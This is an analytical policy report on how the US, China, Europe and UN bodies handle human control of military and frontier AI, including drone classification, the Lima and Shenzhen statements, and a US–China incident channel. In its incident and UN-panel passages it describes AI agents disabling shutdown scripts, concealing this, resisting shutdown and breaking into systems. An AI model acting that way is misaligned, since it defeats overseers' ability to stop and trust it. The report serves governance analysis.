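Suppose an army sends an armed drone to patrol a 20-kilometre square for two hours and attack any enemy tank it recognises. The drone's software does not change during the mission. An operator chose the area and the type of target, watches the flight and can recall the drone, but does not approve each attack.

Under the American directive, this drone is an autonomous weapon despite the recall button, because the operator specified only a type of tank to attack. If the operator had picked out one particular column of tanks, the drone would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior reviews. As it is, the Pentagon could use the drone only after both reviews or with a waiver.

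The drone is lethal, but it meets none of the other four conditions in China's formula. A person set its task and can intervene, the operator can stop it, it looks for tanks instead of attacking everything, and it does not learn. It would probably count as acceptable if it also complied with the laws of war.

The European answer depends on what counts as control. France and Germany's approach would probably allow the drone within limits, because a commander sent it to a defined area for a defined time. Someone could reasonably object under the European Parliament's wording, because the drone selects the individual tank and decides when to attack.

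The formulas differ more if the army removes the recall function.

| Formula | Drone that an operator can recall | Same drone without recall |
|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Allowed after two senior reviews | No express ban, but hard to approve, because the Pentagon's AI principles require a way to deactivate a misbehaving system |
| China's working paper (2022) | Probably acceptable | Neither acceptable nor on the list of unacceptable weapons |
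| France and Germany's two levels | Probably allowed within limits | Disputed, since a commander still sets the task |
| European Parliament (2018) | Disputed | Probably banned |

The right-hand column shows why China's list may rule out almost nothing. The drone without recall is lethal, and after launch nobody controls it or can stop it. It still is not on the list, because it distinguishes between targets and does not learn. An army could make it far more dangerous, for example by sending thousands at once, without making it indiscriminate or able to learn.

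The natural reading is that a weapon must meet all five conditions to be unacceptable. If any one were enough, the first would ban every lethal weapon. A weapon that met all five would kill regardless of its target, which the laws of war already prohibit, and its own army could not stop it. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban without giving up anything it is likely to build.

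China's paper also says that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. If that is a firm requirement, it is in one respect stricter than the American directive, which does not require every autonomous weapon to have an override. A treaty that made the paper's rules for both acceptable and unacceptable weapons binding would restrict armies considerably. But China proposed a ban only on unacceptable weapons, and the paper does not explain what should happen to a weapon that fits neither category.

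An operator may be unable to recall a drone that has a recall function, because the enemy can jam its radio link. Armies in Ukraine jam each other's links, which is one reason for building drones that can finish an attack alone. The American directive partly covers this case by requiring a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area to break it off or request the operator's input. China's paper does not specify whether "at any time" includes when the link is down.

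### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's summary, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for care and responsibility in developing military AI. The Chinese government's summary also included the point about nuclear weapons. The commitment is a political statement that neither president signed.

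The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI that month. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits those talks with producing the Lima agreement. In July China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the two countries still reached the Lima agreement four months later.

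The 2022 promise covered more than the Lima statement. In it, the three Western governments said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so it leaves out most of the ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. An AI system might one day combine satellite and radar data and report an attack with 98 percent confidence. If the report was false and a president with a few minutes to respond launched because of it, the launch would still comply with the Lima commitment, because a human made the decision.

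AI could choose the targets, estimate the casualties and draw up three options for a leader, who would still decide, but only among those options.

In command systems, AI could relay orders, sort incoming messages or decide which reports reach the leader first. The statement also does not address orders given in advance. A leader might authorise a system to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the capital, and claim that a human had made the decision.

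Neither China nor the United States has agreed to let the other verify that it is keeping its commitments on human control. The relevant software is among the most secret in either country, and either military could change it after an inspection.

According to AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed that the two governments extend the agreement to other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and that they work out more detailed controls and agree on red lines. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. Britain and France have already accepted a broader promise than the one made in Lima, so Russia is the most important of the three countries he names.

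The Lima statement arguably required no concession from either government, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, an AFP report from May 2026, noted that little more had followed. It also quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who thinks China has little willingness "to make and abide by robust international commitments on AI safety". The statement is still a useful starting point, because a Chinese negotiator who has accepted human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons would find it hard to refuse to discuss what the person deciding needs to know.

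### The Shenzhen understanding

President Trump and Xi went beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He described the understanding to the television channel CNBC on 20 November, after returning from the summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him putting it in three ways, using the administration's term "SI" (super intelligence) for AI:

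- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

These three commitments differ in scope. The first covers every military decision AI makes, while the second covers only major actions. The third covers only the launch of a major operation, so AI could run the operation alone after that.

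Treasury Secretary Bessent's televised remarks are good evidence that the Americans consider human involvement to be agreed. They are weak evidence of exactly what China accepted, because they do not commit China to his wording and the Reuters report quotes no Chinese official or agreed text. In Lima, by contrast, both governments included the same point in their own summaries.

In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) observes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The first undefined word is "major", which could refer to the number of people killed, the importance of the target or the risk of starting a war. An AI system that shut down a port's computers might kill nobody and still provoke a war. The directive would not apply in that case because it excludes cyber capabilities.

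"Involved" is just as vague. It could mean that a person approves each attack, watches and can step in, or only orders the operation. On the weakest reading, the drone that hunts tanks would satisfy any of Bessent's versions, because a person chose its task. A general who launched ten thousand of these drones would also have been involved in a major operation, even though no person had chosen which tanks to attack.

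The understanding could still help in a crisis. If an AI system fired on a foreign ship without orders, either government could say that this broke a shared rule and that it had not intended an attack. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, warned in May that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to AI Safety in China. She suggested joint exercises and ways to communicate about AI incidents. In September the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, which would work better if both sides already knew which incidents to report.

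### Declarations and the UN talks

Most countries that have endorsed a declaration on military AI did so at or around a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. None of the declarations is legally binding, and China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, have become less willing to sign them.

| Declaration | Governments endorsing it | United States | China |
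|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

France, Germany and the Netherlands were among the signatories of the A Coruña declaration, which affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing.

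The Seoul Blueprint repeated the Western promise of human control over actions that inform and carry out nuclear decisions. China declined to endorse it, but two months later Xi accepted the narrower wording in Lima. China may have been willing to promise human control of the decision but not of warning and command systems. It might also have objected to something else in the Blueprint or preferred to deal with Washington directly.

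Countries have been discussing a binding treaty in Geneva for much longer, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2023 the UN secretary-general called on countries to conclude one by 2026, and the convention's members told a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. By 2025 the group's draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American and European terms and added a qualifier as vague as "appropriate" or "meaningful".

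At a review conference in November 2026, the members had to decide what to do next. Midway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states supporting a legally binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate one within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian.

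The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. On 21 November, members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports. The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

The Guardian's account emphasises Russian objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The American position in Geneva does not contradict what Bessent said about Shenzhen, which had taken place two days earlier, because a government can promise that humans will be involved in major military actions and still refuse a treaty that would let others define "involved".

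Supporters of a ban could now negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russian or American consent, and they could define human control far more strictly than a consensus text would allow. But the United States and Russia never joined either of those treaties, and they would have no duty to join this one.

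## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. After the second round, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They described this result in almost identical words, but they have often disagreed about what the talks are for. In 2024 the Americans raised the danger of runaway AI, while the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls. By 2026 Xi Jinping kept asking that AI stay under human control, while American officials were more worried about powerful models reaching hackers and terrorists.

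### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside, California, that their experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology for the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation (White House, 2024). China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) (White House, 2024).

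China's delegation included many technical agencies, but they played a supporting role. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, rather than the officials who usually negotiate on AI governance. Geopolitechs infers that China treated the talks much like earlier talks on climate, as cooperation that could steady the whole relationship. The Americans had sent specialists to manage particular dangers, but any who wanted to compare tests for dangerous capabilities would have been talking to a delegation whose leaders were responsible for relations with Washington.

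Before the meeting, Xinhua said that the two sides would discuss technological risks and global governance, according to SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at the meeting, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally suspect a "trap" whenever American diplomats propose to limit a capability.

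Sullivan is not a neutral witness, but the Chinese government's account confirms that its delegation objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The American delegation complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, which Geopolitechs takes to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The two sides also wanted different forums for global rules. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role, while the Americans spoke only of building a "global consensus".

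The first AI Safety Governance Framework, released four months after the Geneva talks, showed that some Chinese officials took runaway AI seriously. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which guides the committee that produced the framework, had attended the talks but had not led the Chinese delegation.

The meeting produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, called the results "modest". The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came after the meeting, in November 2024. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" and told the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue.

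The new administration was at first lukewarm about a broad dialogue on AI safety, according to Geopolitechs, and its negotiations with China on AI mostly concerned chips and computing power. The two governments went more than two years without official talks on AI, which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called "remarkable" given how fast the technology was moving and how many incidents it was causing (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

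### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced anything by then, but Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in television interviews.

Trump was unsure about the idea in his Fox News interview, which Geopolitechs transcribed. The interviewer asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails "so that AI does not go crazy". Trump replied that it was a little hard to put on guardrails while they were competing, but moments later said "we want to have some guardrails".

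Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leading American models were becoming more powerful very quickly. He cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example of a sudden jump and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. He said the "two A.I. superpowers" would therefore set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

Mythos probably did more to change American views than Chinese ones. Chinese policy experts were asking for talks before Anthropic announced the model in April. AI Safety in China reports that at Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, and that in Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. The American government had been the reluctant side, but within weeks of the announcement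 its treasury secretary was explaining why it would talk. Mythos can't be the whole explanation, because Trump's visit would have given the two governments a reason to announce something anyway.

On the day Trump arrived, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay that also cited the Mythos model as recent evidence that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global problem. The think tank warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead the world towards an effective framework.

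The essay was about a much broader danger than the one Bessent described. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted the talks to cover loss of control over AI agents and terrorist misuse, as well as employment, climate change and public health. None of these experts speaks for the government, and the official announcement gave no agenda, but their views suggest what a Chinese delegation might raise.

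Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China could exchange incident reports and testing methods with the United States but would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

Her warning about open-source models conflicts directly with Bessent's aim. A hacker can get a powerful model by stealing its weights, by tricking the company that hosts it, or by downloading it. American developers can make theft and trickery harder. But many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so a serious effort to keep models from non-state actors would sooner or later involve asking China to restrict open release, a practice Xi still supports.

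The trade negotiators took over the dialogue. A Fudan University analysis from around the time of the summit contrasted this with 2024, when diplomats and science officials ran the talks. The choice was practical, because the trade teams met often and had a stable working relationship. Fudan expected the change to push the talks towards export controls and other trade questions.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

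Accounts of the plans for the second round conflicted. Reuters reported in July that the two governments would discuss AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Sources later told the agency that Bessent would lead the American side in mid-September, but a White House official said there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting" then, according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026), published two weeks before the summit, quoted Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

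Each side explained the other's interest in talks in a way that flattered itself. Bessent had said in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind". According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at its July conference in Shanghai.

The officials met in New York on 19 and 20 September and discussed AI within the regular trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The two delegations were better matched than in Geneva because economic officials led both. This made it easier to reach an agreement, though AI safety specialists might have written a different one.

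Bessent concentrated on setting up an incident channel. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security. The proposal was narrower than the brakes Xie had asked for, because it would alert a government that something had gone wrong but would not make an accident less likely.

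Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the night of the 25th, the White House published a fact sheet that included both the dialogue and the channel. For some hours before that, the summit seemed to have produced nothing formal on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, that the leaders had finished "without a formal AI agreement", although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. On 26 September the Chinese government published its own list of eight results, with AI seventh.

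The Chinese wording below comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording comes from Stan's report and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
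| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two sides' wording is so close that their officials must have worked from a shared draft. The obvious difference is the name for the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported. Chinese officials have not adopted that name, whether or not Xi agreed to it. The Chinese government used "AI" throughout its list, and Xinhua used the ordinary term for artificial intelligence again in November.

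"Super intelligence" normally means AI that far surpasses humans, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could take the name literally and argue that its model did not qualify. This is unlikely to cause trouble between officials who know each other, because the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, but a treaty would need to define it.

The phrase "next exchange" suggests that both governments counted the New York talks as the first round of the dialogue. Neither published text commits them to more than exchanging views. Even so, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

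### What would count as an incident

Neither government has published a definition of an AI incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel and what the two sides would tell each other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

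Bessent has given the best clue. He said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Together with the earlier American proposal about threats to national security, this gives a rough test, which can be tried on some invented cases:

- An agent escapes from an American laboratory and shuts down a Chinese port. This would almost certainly qualify.
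- Thieves steal the weights of an American model but have not used them. Bessent's concern about non-state actors suggests that it should qualify, though nobody in China has been harmed yet.
- A model in a Chinese laboratory disables its shutdown script and hides this from its developers, but does no damage. Researchers would learn more from this case than from the others, but it would be easy to argue that it threatens nobody's security.
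- A faked video of a leader causes unrest in several Chinese cities. China's emergency guidelines could rank this at their highest level, but American officials might see it as ordinary disinformation.
- Criminals download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack an American bank. The model is Chinese, but the Chinese government may know nothing about the attack, so the warning would have to come from the victim's side.

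The third case is the most relevant to losing control of AI but the least likely to be reported, because a government that disclosed it would embarrass one of its own companies in front of a rival. The government might also not know about it, since it relies on companies to report such behaviour, and neither China's emergency guidelines nor American federal law clearly requires them to.

Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison works for an accident that looks like an attack, where one government needs to explain itself quickly. It works less well for everything else on the list, because private companies run the models, while Soviet and American leaders controlled their own missiles. The first person to notice a problem with a model would probably be an engineer or a hacked customer.

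Leaving the term vague for now has some advantages. Officials might have argued for years if they had to agree on a definition first, as diplomats have over autonomous weapons, and a vague term lets either side call early about something nobody foresaw. But a government can always decide afterwards that its own accident did not qualify. A short list of agreed examples would reduce that problem without a full definition. AI Safety in China reports that Xiao had proposed something similar before the May summit, including technical exchanges on testing and a dialogue about terminology.

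The two armed forces agreed in September to conclude their own memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government has explained which line an officer should use if a military AI system malfunctions.

### What Trump and Xi said about control

At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi said during the same visit that AI must develop under human control.

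Trump and Xi again differed on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit that China hosted. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi told him that the two countries should increase their contacts and coordination, prevent the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report.

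Xi's and Trump's statements don't show that they disagree about whether AI should be controlled, because Xi was describing a goal and Trump was objecting to a means. Bessent had said nine days earlier that he expected the two sides to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", which is hard to distinguish from Xi's position. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as he described it, rests on the same idea.

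Xi's sentence also commits him to very little, because it sets no limit on what Chinese companies may build. His government had already rejected the September call for slower development. Unlike Trump, who openly rejects international rules, Xi welcomes cooperation, but he has so far offered no limits. A Chinese diplomat could fairly reply that nobody can negotiate limits with a president who has already ruled out global rules.

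Both governments competed hard while they talked. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. After the summit, AsiaOne reported, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained. The Chinese delegation had complained about such restrictions in Geneva two and a half years earlier.

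### The November exchange and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later the talks were still expected. In his comments after the summit, as reported on 21 November, Bessent discussed the understanding on military AI, chips and tariffs, but did not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue or model testing.

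Trump and Xi exchanged views on AI in November, so each government could claim to have kept its promise as worded in both September texts. That exchange would still fall well short of what Bessent had described, because the two presidents are unlikely to have compared methods for testing models. If officials met separately, it is not clear who led the meeting.

The incident channel is in a similar state. On 10 November, Bessent described it as one the two sides had "agreed to establish", which suggests that it was not yet working. Since then, there has been no public sign that anyone has tested or used it. Governments rarely announce such calls, so it may be in use, but a channel that both sides wanted people to rely on would normally have a named office at each end.

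The Shenzhen meeting may help indirectly. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AI would fit naturally into the plan, but neither government has said it will be included.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Bessent said in his speech that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The main business left for Miami appears to be trade, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. As of early December, no AI agenda for the meeting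 was known.

The United States is hosting the summit and has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI in Miami would more likely come from the two leaders' meeting. The simplest step would be to announce who answers the incident channel and to name one or two kinds of incident that each side promises to report. Neither leader would have to accept a limit on AI development, and Trump could present the step as crisis communication instead of the global regulation he opposes. However, the trade officials trying to save the tariff truce would probably have to arrange it at the same time.

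## Control of AI in multilateral declarations and bodies

In November 2023 China, the United States and the European Union signed a declaration that named control of AI as a problem. The three have not agreed on wording about it at any later summit. One summit went further, but without China, and the next two dropped the subject. The debate has since moved to the United Nations, where a panel of scientists has defined loss of control and the Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI. China has also founded its own international AI organisation.

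### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the summit's declaration, which Digital Watch reproduces, 28 countries and the EU warned of misuse of the most capable models and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They attributed these risks partly to how poorly people understood what the models could do. Fortune (2023) considered the declaration mostly a good snapshot of how its signatories saw AI.

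The 2023 Bletchley Declaration warns of risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It does not specify whether a model should follow the intent of its developer, its user or its government. "Issues of control" is also vague and could cover a chatbot that ignores a single instruction. This vagueness probably made the sentence easier to sign. The declaration encouraged developers to explain how they would measure and reduce such risks, but it created no duties.

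The next summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, a week after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement warning of models that might "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. This warning is much closer to what researchers mean by loss of control. China attended but did not sign. The passage on oversight was probably not the main obstacle, because four months later China's AI Safety Governance Framework described AI that copies itself and seeks power. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, did join the companies that promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

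At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and the EU were among about 60 signatories of a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government wanted more clarity about global governance and more on national security. The statement acknowledged the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul but did not mention loss of control, so we can infer little from the refusals about how either government views that danger.

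All three powers and more than 80 other governments endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and relied on voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could still endorse the declaration because it did not include any such governance.

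| Summit text | United States | China | EU | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Issues of control" |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Models that "evade human oversight" |
| Paris, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | None on loss of control |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None on loss of control |

### The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

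The United States and China each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. Each co-sponsored the other's, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither resolution is binding, and neither covers military AI.

The American resolution, adopted in March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. It encouraged human oversight in the same sense as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, giving the review of automated decisions as an example. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British diplomat Kariuki later credited the United States with the Assembly's first resolution on AI.

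China's resolution, adopted in July, concerned capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and technology to use AI. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, which fits Beijing's complaint about American export controls. The American resolution described what good AI systems should be like, while China's dealt with who should be able to have them, so the texts hardly competed and each government could support the other's. Neither resolution addressed what governments should do if people could no longer stop an AI system.

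### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, a UN General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss it. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and UN officials do not review or approve their findings. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the members and called the panel an overreach by the UN. That month, Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026).

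The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has limited power. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026), published in July, describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, as the news outlet Rudaw reported.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel considers people to have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they cannot reliably direct, limit or stop it, a definition that resembles the one in the EU's code of practice. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned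 goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations. Its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* does point out that failures can cross borders and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This observation is the panel's most useful contribution to diplomacy, because it gives governments a reason to share incident reports even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

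Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical alignment problem. In their view, this sidelines corporate liability, a remedy that already works in other fields. The panel partly agrees, since it called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. A court could hold a company liable for a badly secured test without knowing why its agents misbehaved. But the panel regards agents that hide what they are doing as the graver concern, and liability alone would not give developers a way to train agents that don't. The framing also affects who has to act, because national courts can deal with a careless company, while a flaw in how every developer trains its agents gives governments more reason to work together.

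The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate, which names the UN's development goals and "closing the digital divides between and within countries". The agenda included human oversight as part of human rights, along with transparency and accountability, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. IT-Online reported that Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair, also called for "meaningful human oversight".

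CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation as recurring themes, but not loss of control. Most of the participating countries have no frontier developer, so it's understandable that their delegates spent more time discussing how to get access to AI than how to stop it.

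### The Security Council and the "globalist scheme"

The Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023. A Chinese diplomat said publicly at the meeting that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Ten months later, the Chinese delegation in Geneva reportedly dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic.

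On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first session specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that France justified the Council's involvement by arguing that AI spreads dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Misuse of that expertise falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security more easily than an accident in a company's laboratory would.

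The invited speakers talked about loss of control much more directly. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We could lose control of the future to AI." Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor those systems and keep them safe, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting incidents. He also called for governments to license frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

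Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that a few well-funded companies could meet such demands most easily. That is a reason to examine the details of what Altman and Amodei want, but it doesn't make the danger they describe less real.

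Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He also compared warnings about AI with what he considers false alarms about climate change.

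Trump's speech objected to international bodies controlling AI policy, a position compatible with wanting every model to have a working off switch. But he also dismissed the danger itself, which gave other governments little reason to think that Washington would look for another way to deal with it. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Hours later, standing beside Trump at the White House, Xi Jinping said that AI must always be under human control.

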